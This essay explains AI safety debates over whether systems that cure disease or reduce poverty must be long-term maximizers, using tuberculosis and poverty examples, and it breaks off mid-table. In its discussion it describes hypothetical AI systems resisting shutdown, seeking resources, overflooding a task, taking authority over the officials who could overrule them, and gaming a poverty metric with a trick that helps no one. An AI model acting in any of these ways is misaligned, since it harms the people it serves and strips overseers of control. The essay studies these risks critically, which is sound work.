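# Does an AI system need to be a long-term maximizer to help solve problems like disease and poverty?

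## The argument and its parts

AI safety is the study of how capable AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some researchers in the field think that a system strong enough to cure diseases or end poverty would have to pursue outcomes as far as it could over long periods, which would make it dangerous. Others think that systems with limits on their time, scope or effort could deliver much the same benefits.

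A few terms are central to the dispute. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, adjusting as circumstances change. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word more loosely, for anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats. A *maximizer* picks whatever action it expects to score highest on its objective, with no point at which the result is good enough. A *long-term maximizer* is a maximizer whose objective covers the state of the world far into the future, beyond any assigned task. A *bounded system* has a limit on at least one of the following: the time its objective covers, the part of the world its objective covers, the actions it can take, or how hard it optimizes.

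A health ministry could run a fifteen-year programme to cut tuberculosis deaths in two ways. In the first, it gives a single AI system a budget, laboratories and staff, and tells it to minimize tuberculosis deaths by any route. The instruction has no end date, so deaths after year fifteen still count. In the second, the ministry keeps the fifteen-year target for itself and assigns each of many systems one task, such as reading chest X-rays, proposing drug molecules or planning next month's deliveries. When a system finishes its task, people decide what comes next. The single system is a long-term maximizer if it follows its instruction to the letter, while the many systems are bounded. The two camps disagree about whether the many systems could save roughly as many people as the single one.

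### The premises

The pessimistic case runs like this:

1. Solving problems on the scale of disease or poverty takes very capable AI systems.
2. To be that capable on open-ended problems, a system has to pursue outcomes over long periods.
3. Pursuing outcomes over long periods amounts to maximizing.
4. Long-term maximizers seek resources and resist correction.
5. So AI that is useful enough to solve these problems is dangerous AI.

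The list combines claims that different authors make separately. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents a similar argument, which opens with the claim that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks like scientific research, and that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Premises 2 and 3 go beyond what people will be able to build and make claims about what they would *have* to build to get the benefits.

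The third premise leans on the idea of expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Suppose U counts lives saved, and the programme must choose between a known drug that will save 10,000 people and an untested vaccine that has a 50% chance of saving 30,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The vaccine has an expected utility of 15,000, so a maximizer picks it. Russell traces the idea of maximizing expected utility from Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth, who showed that any agent with suitably consistent preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the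 computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to advanced AI. He argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour, because inconsistent preferences leave a system open to exploitation (the "money pump").

Premise 4 rests on the idea of instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with its other goals. Examples include getting money or computing power and staying switched on. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro argues that a capable robot that values only chess will act to stay on, because it can't play once it is switched off, and that it will also seek more matter, energy and computing time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), generalized this into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that certain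 intermediate aims would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future", so the argument assumes some time horizon. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", noting that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons but nobody would call that a drive.

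Bostrom carried the argument into his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary, points out that one of the argument's suppositions is modest, namely that a superintelligent AI *could* have final goals that are stable and override everything else. Omohundro hedged too, defining drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Neither formulation amounts to the claim that a useful system must have such goals or drives.

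### Who rejects what

Russell gives a reason to accept premise 1, that big problems need very capable systems. By his figures, giving everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in a rich country would mean increasing world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He expects general-purpose AI to achieve this by organizing the use of existing technology far more effectively and at greater scale, setting aside politics and economics. The premise is easiest to attack on that exclusion. If tuberculosis persists mainly because clinics lack money or governments lack interest, a more capable system may add little, and narrow tools may provide most of the help AI can give.

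Premise 2, that this sort of capability requires pursuing outcomes over a long period, has drawn the most argument. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the case for it as a dialogue. If all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of the promising ones would involve choosing actions for their consequences and acquiring resources. In the discussion below the post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added that asking for a finished plan would not avoid this. Each experiment's result determines the next experiment, so a plan that covered every contingency would be a decision tree too large to write down, and something has to keep reasoning as the results come in.

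The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" in the argument with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", then "solve the Riemann hypothesis", then "found a billion-dollar company", and so on up to "take over the galaxy". The argument is otherwise unchanged each time, yet it plainly fails for chess, so he asked what makes it succeed for curing cancer. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo accepted the general picture but wanted to know why tasks would become dangerous at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. He did not dispute that a highly agentic, highly intelligent system would do harm when given almost any task. He was asking how agentic the *first* system able to do a given task would need to be.

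Soares's point about decision trees seems right, but it doesn't fully support premise 2. It shows that reasoning has to continue throughout the tuberculosis programme, without showing that one system must do all of it or that whatever does the reasoning must care about year fifteen. A ministry that reviews results each quarter and hands out new assignments also keeps reasoning as results come in. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly observes that individuals plan badly over long periods, but their institutions extend collective planning across centuries through precedent and norms. Eric Drexler's proposal to organize advanced AI as a set of separate services also contradicts premise 2.

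People who reject premise 3 grant that a system may need to pursue outcomes but deny that it has to maximize them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most precise treatment of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that score only the outcome, not how the system reached it. Such objectives are appealing because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the stated objective is always an approximation of what the designer wants, and they prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable maximizer of a fixed objective of this kind does worse than a system acting at random, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Roughly, the designer would have to list acceptable outcomes in advance, and any particular outcome is unlikely to be achievable. If each has a one-in-a-million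 chance of being achievable, the list needs about a million entries.

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since people who dislike one blackout tend to dislike others, and they relax it only for an idealized case in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. The same paper also offers some support for the other camp. If a penalty keeps the system close to a harmless default policy, then the system does better than the default for some strength of penalty and some approximate objective. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that the right strength exists but not how to find it. Neither proof depends on the length of time the objective covers. The danger in their model comes from competence combined with scoring by outcome, whether the outcome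 is one year away or fifteen.

Russell rejects premise 4's unqualified claim that long-term maximizers resist correction. He agrees that a machine pursuing a *fixed* objective may take pre-emptive steps to protect that objective. He proposes instead a machine that tries to maximize what people want, but is uncertain what that is and learns from their behaviour. He argues that this machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, because their trying to do so is evidence about what they want. It is still a maximizer, so if he is right, premise 4 should be limited to maximizers with fixed objectives.

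*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more bluntly that strict maximization would take away the flexibility that makes language models useful, and that a system set on eliminating every obstacle to its goal would be overwhelmed by an endless list of obstacles and countermeasures. The first objection has some force against premise 3. The second is weaker, because a system can gain a great deal from money or computing power without first listing everything that might go wrong.

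### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers on both sides use the word "horizon" for at least four different things: how long a job takes, how far ahead a system plans, how late a result can come and still count towards the system's reward in training, and how far into the future the system cares what happens. Systems in the tuberculosis programme could differ on all four.

| System | Job takes | Plan reaches | Training reward reaches | System cares about |
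|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduler | a day | a week | the end of the day | today's appointments |
| Strategy drafter | an hour | fifteen years | the reviewers' grade | the quality of the draft |
| Budget adviser trained on simulated epidemics | a week | a year | fifteen simulated years | hard to tell |
| Single system in charge of everything | fifteen years | fifteen years or more | a few months | all future tuberculosis deaths |

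The strategy drafter plans fifteen years ahead but might not care about anything that happens after today. The single system would care about the long run, but its designers would probably train it on much shorter work because nobody can wait fifteen real years for a training signal, so its long-range concern would have to come from somewhere else. The budget adviser's last entry is "hard to tell" because designers can choose a job's length and a training reward, but they can only infer from behaviour what a system has come to care about. The adviser may care about deaths over fifteen years, or it may have learned rules of thumb that happened to score well.

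The same confusion affects the "time horizon", a common measure of AI progress. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines an AI system's time horizon as the highest task difficulty at which the system still succeeds about half the time, and notes that the measure tracks agency without a definition of a goal. A rising time horizon is therefore evidence about the first column of the table, but very little evidence about the last.

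The training-reward horizon has a standard mathematical form. Reinforcement learning is training that makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. In the usual set-up the designers choose a reward function and a discount factor, written γ, and the system learns to maximize the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. Very roughly, the system learns as though it counted the rewards from that many steps in full and ignored the rest.

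If one step is a month and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 1/0.01 = 100 months, a little over eight years. A death averted in month 180, at the end of the programme, counts for 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16 of a death averted today. If γ is 0.9, the effective horizon is ten months, and a death averted in month 180 counts for about six billionths of one averted today. The length of a step matters as much as γ. With a step of one minute, a γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of less than two hours.

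### Four ways to limit a system

A short time limit on what a system cares about is one of several ways to bound it. The ministry could tell its delivery planner to count only this quarter's deaths (time), or only deaths in one district (scope). It could allow the planner only to order approved drugs from approved suppliers (actions). Or it could have the planner stop searching once it finds a plan with a 95% chance of meeting the target (effort). Bostrom's terms "genie" and "sovereign" mark the two ends of the range. *TaskAGI open problems* describes his genie as a system that carries out short-term goals its users choose, and his sovereign as one that makes long-term plans and carries out open-ended operations of its own.

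Limiting a goal in one way does not necessarily limit it in others. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small region of space. It would still have reason to gather resources from everywhere else, to build defences around the region and computers to work out how best to run it. *Task goal*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about effort using the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Suppose the broomstick must fill a cauldron by one o'clock, and a full cauldron earns the top score, with nothing extra for more water. If the broomstick maximizes expected utility, it will keep adding water until the workshop floods, because its cameras may be faulty and each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. A broomstick that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance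 of filling the cauldron to 90% has no such reason to continue, although that rule still allows a plan that floods the workshop.

Limits on actions have worked best in everyday use. Chess programs beat every human player without trying to acquire anything. In the discussion of Raemon's post, Zvi Mowshowitz attributed this to designers being able to describe all the legal moves and confine the search to them. He doubted that the confinement would hold in a general system told to become the best at chess by any means it could find. Omohundro was even more pessimistic about such barriers, at least those meant to stop a capable system from improving itself, because he expected the system to treat them as problems to solve. The tuberculosis planner falls somewhere between the chess program and the general system. Its permitted orders are easy to list, but the list doesn't describe what each order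 will set off among suppliers, clinics and patients.

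## What curing diseases requires, and what AI has contributed

Drug developers divide the work of curing a disease into stages, and different people usually work on each, whereas in the pessimistic case it is one long, open-ended problem. In the tuberculosis programme, biologists would study how the bacterium survives in the lungs, and they or others would pick a target, usually a protein that a drug could block. Chemists would design a molecule to block it, and researchers would test that molecule in animals and then in people. A regulator would review the evidence, and the health service would get the drug to patients.

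The table below lists these stages in order. The times for laboratory and animal work come from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The trial times are general figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces, and a tuberculosis drug could take longer.

| Stage | What sets the pace | Can people check the result? | What the next stage needs from it |
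|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Cultures take days or weeks; data are noisy and incomplete | Partly, by repeating experiments | A finding and the data behind it |
| Target | Few clues about which proteins matter in patients | Poorly, until a drug reaches patients | The name of a protein and the case for it |
| Molecule | Making compounds and testing them | Yes, often within weeks | A compound and its test results |
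| Animal tests | Months or more | Yes for the animals, less so for people | A safe starting dose and a list of concerns |
| Human trials | Recruiting patients, then waiting for outcomes; roughly 2 to 6½ years over three phases | Yes, though slowly | Trial data |
| Approval | The regulator's review and the strength of the evidence | Yes, if the data are open to outsiders | A licence with conditions |
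| Delivery | Money, staff, supplies, and patients finishing their treatment | Yes, through counts of cases and deaths | Nothing, as this stage continues indefinitely |

An AI system working on one stage of drug development doesn't need to pass a goal on to the next stage. The system that picked the target protein doesn't need to be running when the clinical trial begins, or to have any goal for how the trial turns out. Medical research already works this way. The biologist who first describes a protein often has no part in developing the drug that blocks it decades later.

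Later stages do constrain earlier ones, though. The molecule that kills the most bacteria in a dish may be useless if it spoils in the heat or interacts badly with the HIV drugs that many tuberculosis patients take. Drug developers therefore write a target product profile, which lists what the finished drug must do, what it may cost and how clinics will store it. A system can use that profile to design molecules that suit the later stages without having any goals about those stages. The profile will miss things, and someone has to revise it when a trial gives unexpected results.

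The better people can check a stage's output, the more the ministry can rely on a system it doesn't fully trust. A chemist can test a proposed molecule within weeks, but the case for a proposed target can look excellent for years until patients fail to improve. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33% of those pass Phase 2, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase 3. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases.

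### The case for compressing decades into years

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It could carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. He envisions it as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments and directs the people or robots who carry them out, rather than only analysing data that people have collected.

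His argument depends on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of the system could pursue them at once.

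These clues all come from discoveries that succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of clever ideas that failed in the laboratory, so it's hard to tell how often a lack of ingenuity held research back. Repeated success by the same people may also reflect better equipment and easier access to funding, which extra intelligence would not provide by itself.

Amodei lists several limits on how much intelligence can speed up research. Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people and their laws restrict what researchers can do, and physical laws can't be broken. For these reasons he is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects some of the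 limits to loosen over time, for instance if AI develops laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

The virtual biologist in Amodei's forecast is an agent, because it plans experiments and adjusts to their results, so the essay supports the claim that solving big problems requires capable agents. But the longest tasks he mentions last weeks, and copies of the system can work on unrelated problems or collaborate as people do. His argument about biology doesn't require any copy to care about the state of medicine ten years later.

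### Data, living tissue and the wait for proof

Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, thinks AI companies have misjudged what is holding medicine back. In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), she accepts that AI speeds up parts of cancer research but disputes the promise that superintelligence will cure the disease. The summary of her interview in the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* lists biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives as bigger obstacles than a shortage of intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) gives two of her examples: AI can't analyse patient data that nobody collected, and a treatment is flawed if patients risk bankruptcy to get it.

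Amodei also lists complexity and missing data as limits, but he and Javorsky differ on how much a sufficiently capable system could do about them. Amodei would have AI run the experiments that produce the missing data. His answer to the point about bankruptcy is weaker. He says that once developers have a drug, it generally reaches patients, but he concedes that eradicating an infectious disease depends on poverty and inequality, which he treats separately.

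A 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, explains why the missing data is hard to produce. A biopsy captures a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch those same cells become resistant to a drug. Researchers can watch cells grow in a dish, but those cells lack the rest of the body. Breast tumours, for example, send proteins through the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer to spread there, which a dish of breast cells would not reveal. Biologists also have no equations for the body like those forecasters use to describe the atmosphere. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the publication that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, which requires many small decisions based on faint signals.

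The wait is longest in human trials, which measure outcomes such as survival or five years without disease. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues in the same article that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't speed up proving that it works. Amodei thinks a very good drug does speed up the proof. He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and it takes a huge trial to detect so small a benefit. His counterexample is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

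A little statistics helps to separate the two claims. Suppose a trial compares two groups of equal size on some measure of health. Let δ be the true difference between the groups' averages, and let σ be the standard deviation, which describes how much patients vary. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of patients needed in each group is about

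*n* ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Each group needs about 256 patients if the drug's effect is a quarter of the standard deviation, but only about 64 if the effect is twice as large. A better drug lets the ministry finish recruiting much sooner, as Amodei says. But if the endpoint is relapse within two years of treatment, the researchers still have to follow the last patient for two years, as Teslo says. The COVID-19 vaccines avoided most of that wait because so many people were catching the disease that the trials produced results within months. Tuberculosis can lie dormant for years, so an equally effective tuberculosis vaccine would take longer to test.

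PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase 2 success rate of 45% for young companies built around AI, against 29% for the industry, though it notes that the data are limited. If the difference is real and success rates in the other phases stay at the FDA's figures, the number of drugs that have to enter trials for each one that gets through falls from about 18 to about 12. A programme that tests its drugs one after another would then get a working drug years sooner. If it tests them all at once, proving the successful drug would take as long as before, but having fewer drugs to test would save money and spare patients some useless treatments.

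A better endpoint would shorten the follow-up. If a blood test could reliably predict relapse, a trial could end after the test. Amodei and Teslo both want such endpoints. AI could help to validate them, but as Transformer points out, the data to train it would have to come from human trials running at today's pace. Teslo's remedy is to run more early trials in people and start them faster, while Amodei also wants regulators to demand less of such trials.

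### Research or the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI will matter most in research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that private and public research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, roughly a fifth of the total of about 1.9% a year. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. They conclude that AI will speed up both medical progress and economic growth mainly by automating ordinary work across the economy.

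They also doubt that AI will automate science before it automates everything else. They went through 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, was among those six. Automating the whole job would take physical skill, coordination with people and the ability to complete complex projects over long periods. By the time AI can do that, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

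If they are right, a few narrow tools won't be enough. A system that designs good molecules doesn't help a clinic without a nurse or a laboratory waiting for a shipment. But their figures measure economic output, which is a poor guide to a cure's value. A cheap drug that ended tuberculosis could save an enormous number of lives while adding little to GDP. They also grant that automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

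Erdil and Barnett's argument counts against narrow tools but not against bounded systems. Automating an economy means putting many systems into many jobs, which looks more like the ministry's collection of assigned systems than its single system in charge of everything. They do expect full automation of research to involve long projects, but the length of a project doesn't determine how far ahead the systems working on it have to care.

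### What AI has done so far

AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known success of AI in biology. Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape determines what a protein can stick to. Working out the shapes of a few proteins under a microscope could take a doctoral student years. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks, and it has no goal about what people do with the prediction. DeepMind released its predictions for the proteins in the human body in July 2021, and the work earned a Nobel Prize in 2024.

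Transformer explains why predicting protein structure suited AI unusually well. The Protein Data Bank already held an enormous collection of known structures in a standard format. The answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and scientists already had ways to check it. Cancer research has none of these advantages. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, no comparable data bank exists, and the right answer could be anything from a pill to a therapy made of living cells. Even if researchers knew the shape of every protein perfectly, they would still be far from understanding why tumours spread.

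Insilico Medicine used AI in successive stages of developing rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design the molecule. According to the company's own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, going from the target to a candidate ready for formal preclinical development took about 18 months. Raminderpal Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) puts the traditional time for this at three to four years.

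*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase 2a trial, in which researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. They measured safety and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. That is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse, but each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and Singh says the result needs confirming in more people. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 people for a year, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Phase 3 alone will therefore take about three years, longer than the roughly two years AI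 may have saved at the design stage.

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, which its editors last checked on 18 November. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, its developer, has a target date for the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027, so the first approval is unlikely to come before the end of 2026. Even if zasocitinib is approved, people will argue over whether to call it an AI drug. The company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the company's head of research has said he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

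China's regulator has given conditional approval to Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that researchers at Westlake University began with a library of 49 billion compounds and used a laboratory screening technique to reduce it to just over a hundred. An AI model cut the list to nine in days, and six of the nine performed well in tests. AI then helped to refine the chosen molecule. Getting from the discovery of the candidate to the end of the clinical trials took three and a half years. AI's work here was useful but narrow, and there is no agreed threshold for whether it makes Mprosevir an "AI-discovered" drug.

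Research agents come closer to Amodei's virtual biologist. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his team had spent ten years studying how certain antibiotic-resistant bacteria arise. They had concluded, but not published, that the bacteria build tails from different viruses, which let them spread between hosts. When Penadés asked Google's "AI co-scientist" the same question, it reached the same idea in two days, according to *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm!*, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of a BBC story. It also suggested an idea the team had never considered and has since started to work on.

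Comparing two days with ten years overstates the saving. Penadés chose the question, and he knew from his earlier work that it was worth asking. Some of the ten years were spent on laboratory experiments, which the co-scientist didn't do. He could also recognize the right answer at once because he already had it. The new idea is a fairer test of how useful the tool is, and the team has to investigate it at the usual speed.

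Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that the company's AI model found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 20 leads, which Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. In the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a short repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Human scientists then ran all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

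Outside scientists have been cautious about the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who found the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his own unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen group said it had been sharing its research with Claude.

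If that material influenced the agents, they deserve much less credit for spotting the pattern. The match between the two findings doesn't prove that it did, because other groups were searching in the same area. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. According to Anthropic, the agents worked for less than a day on a question that people had chosen, and people took over for the experiments. The dispute over how original the agents were doesn't affect whether they needed a goal that lasted beyond the search.

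### What a longer-lived goal would add

More intelligence would help at nearly every stage of the tuberculosis programme. Better predictions about drug targets would mean fewer failures in Phase 2, stronger drugs would need smaller trials, and new ways of measuring disease could allow earlier endpoints. A system can do any of this by being better at each task. Giving it goals for the year 2060 wouldn't help, because it would still have to wait just as long for cultures to grow and to see whether patients relapse.

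A longer-term goal matters when a decision's costs and benefits fall years apart. The ministry could start a ten-year study of 20,000 people today to learn which blood markers predict tuberculosis. The study would speed up later trials but save nobody this year. A budgeting system that counted only this quarter's deaths would spend the money on existing drugs instead.

Drug resistance is a sharper example of the same problem. If the programme produces an excellent new drug, a delivery planner that counts only this quarter's deaths would give it to every patient at once. But wider use gives the bacterium more chances to evolve resistance, and in ten years the drug might no longer work. A planner that counts deaths over all fifteen years might keep the drug for patients whom the older drugs can't cure. Making the quarterly planner more intelligent would not solve this, because it could predict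 the resistance perfectly and still have no reason to prevent it.

The ministry could get the better decision from the quarterly planner by adding a rule that reserves the new drug for resistant infections. Someone would have to foresee the problem, but a separate system with no control over deliveries could forecast resistance. That system would need to predict the next fifteen years accurately, but it wouldn't need any goals about them. However, people can't check a fifteen-year forecast when they most need it, just as they can't check the choice of a drug target until patients take the drug. The ministry would also need to notice each new trade-off like this before its planners had done much damage.

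Giving the planner a fifteen-year goal would deal with most such trade-offs without a separate rule for each, but it would create a new problem near the end. In year fourteen the planner would have little reason to protect the drug for patients in year sixteen, and it might release the remaining stock to everyone. A goal with no end date would avoid this, but it would make the planner a long-term maximizer if the planner also pushed that goal as far as it could. Its designers could instead keep the fifteen-year limit and score the planner partly on the share of infections the drug can still cure on the final day, which laboratories could measure at the time.

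## What reducing poverty requires, and what AI has contributed

Most of what extremely poor people lack already exists, whereas the tuberculosis programme may have to wait years for a better drug. Farmers know how to grow enough food, engineers know how to pipe clean water, and chemists worked out the common medicines long ago. Poor people go without because they can't pay, because their governments are weak or corrupt, or because nobody has built the roads they need. Extra intelligence is therefore less obviously useful for reducing poverty than for finding a drug.

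According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, 811 million people live in extreme poverty in 2026, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990. The Bank draws the line at $3 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. Most of the fall came from economic growth in East and South Asia. Progress has since stalled, and the Bank projects that the number will rise by 2030 unless growth per person picks up. Daniel Gerszon Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) reports that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance.

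*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that giving every poor household exactly enough money to reach the extreme poverty line would cost only 0.08% of world GDP a year. But no government knows how far each household falls below the line. Living-standards surveys typically reach between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000, so officials rely on signs that are easier to check, such as what a house is made of. The study uses surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to measure how well such signs predict what a household consumes. It then calculates the cheapest set of payments that would cut extreme poverty in those countries from 13% to 1%.

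The study estimated the cost at $211 billion a year, or $304 billion (0.28% of world GDP) when extended to the whole world. Both figures use the World Bank's older poverty line of $2.15 a day, and using the $3 line raises the cost by 64%. If officials knew every household's living standard, the same reduction in the shortfall would cost about $53 billion, a quarter of the $211 billion. Estimating who is poor from incomplete data is a prediction problem, which suits AI well. The remaining $53 billion would still have to be funded, and the study expects that most of the countries would need money from abroad.

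Governments would have to make these payments every year. The calculation also leaves out how so much new money would affect prices, wages and investment.

### Amodei's hopes and doubts

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because an economy is complex and depends heavily on what people will agree to do. He worries particularly about corruption, because corruption and poverty worsen each other. He doubts that an AI system could plan a whole economy without markets, and he thinks governments will not and should not hand their economic policy over to one.

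He is most hopeful about getting medicine to people. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving. Some inventions would make delivery easier. A single-dose malaria vaccine would require far fewer clinic visits than treating each new infection, and altering mosquitoes so they can't carry the disease might take only a few central decisions.

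He bases his hopes for growth on several East Asian economies that grew about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Their planners pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports, and he thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. In what he calls a dream scenario, such decisions add 10% a year to growth in developing countries, and the spread of new technology adds another 10%. Sub-Saharan Africa has a GDP of about $2,000 per person. At 20% annual growth, that would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, ignoring population growth.

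The East Asian record shows that good decisions can matter enormously, but it doesn't show that other countries lacked only the intelligence to make them. Economists have been discussing export-led growth for decades, so a government that hasn't tried it probably knows about it. An official who profits from selling import licences won't abolish them just because an AI adviser has a better model of trade. Amodei partly concedes this when he asks how to get governments to adopt such advisers while respecting their right to decide for themselves. Better advice would help most where leaders want growth but don't know how to achieve it.

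### Putting a system in charge of the poverty rate

Suppose a government told a single AI system to get the poverty rate as low as possible over the next thirty years. The result would depend on taxes, schools, courts, trade and whether the country stays at peace. A new minister can cancel a school-building plan, whereas a drug kills the bacterium no matter who is in office. If the system could only give advice, every rejected recommendation would leave the poverty rate higher than it could have been. To get the rate as low as possible, the system would need authority over budgets and the people who could reverse its decisions. A national income target would require the same authority for the same reasons.

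A government can pursue long-term growth without giving an AI system control of the economy. East Asian planners did so without controlling their entire economies. An AI system could forecast the effects of each policy and leave ministers to choose every year. Ministers sometimes abandon good policies before the benefits appear, but if they couldn't overrule the system, they would also be unable to abandon bad ones. A policy can be bad even when the poverty rate looks excellent.

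In this example, a system has $1 a day to spend on five people who each live on less than $3 a day. The table compares two ways of spending the money and a trick that gives the people nothing.

| Person | Income now | After giving $1 to those nearest the line | After giving $1 to the poorest | *Estimated* income after the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.80 | $3.00 | $2.80 | $3.20 |
| B | $2.60 | $3.00 | $2.60 | $3.00 |
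| C | $2.60 | $3.00 | $2.60 | $3.00 |
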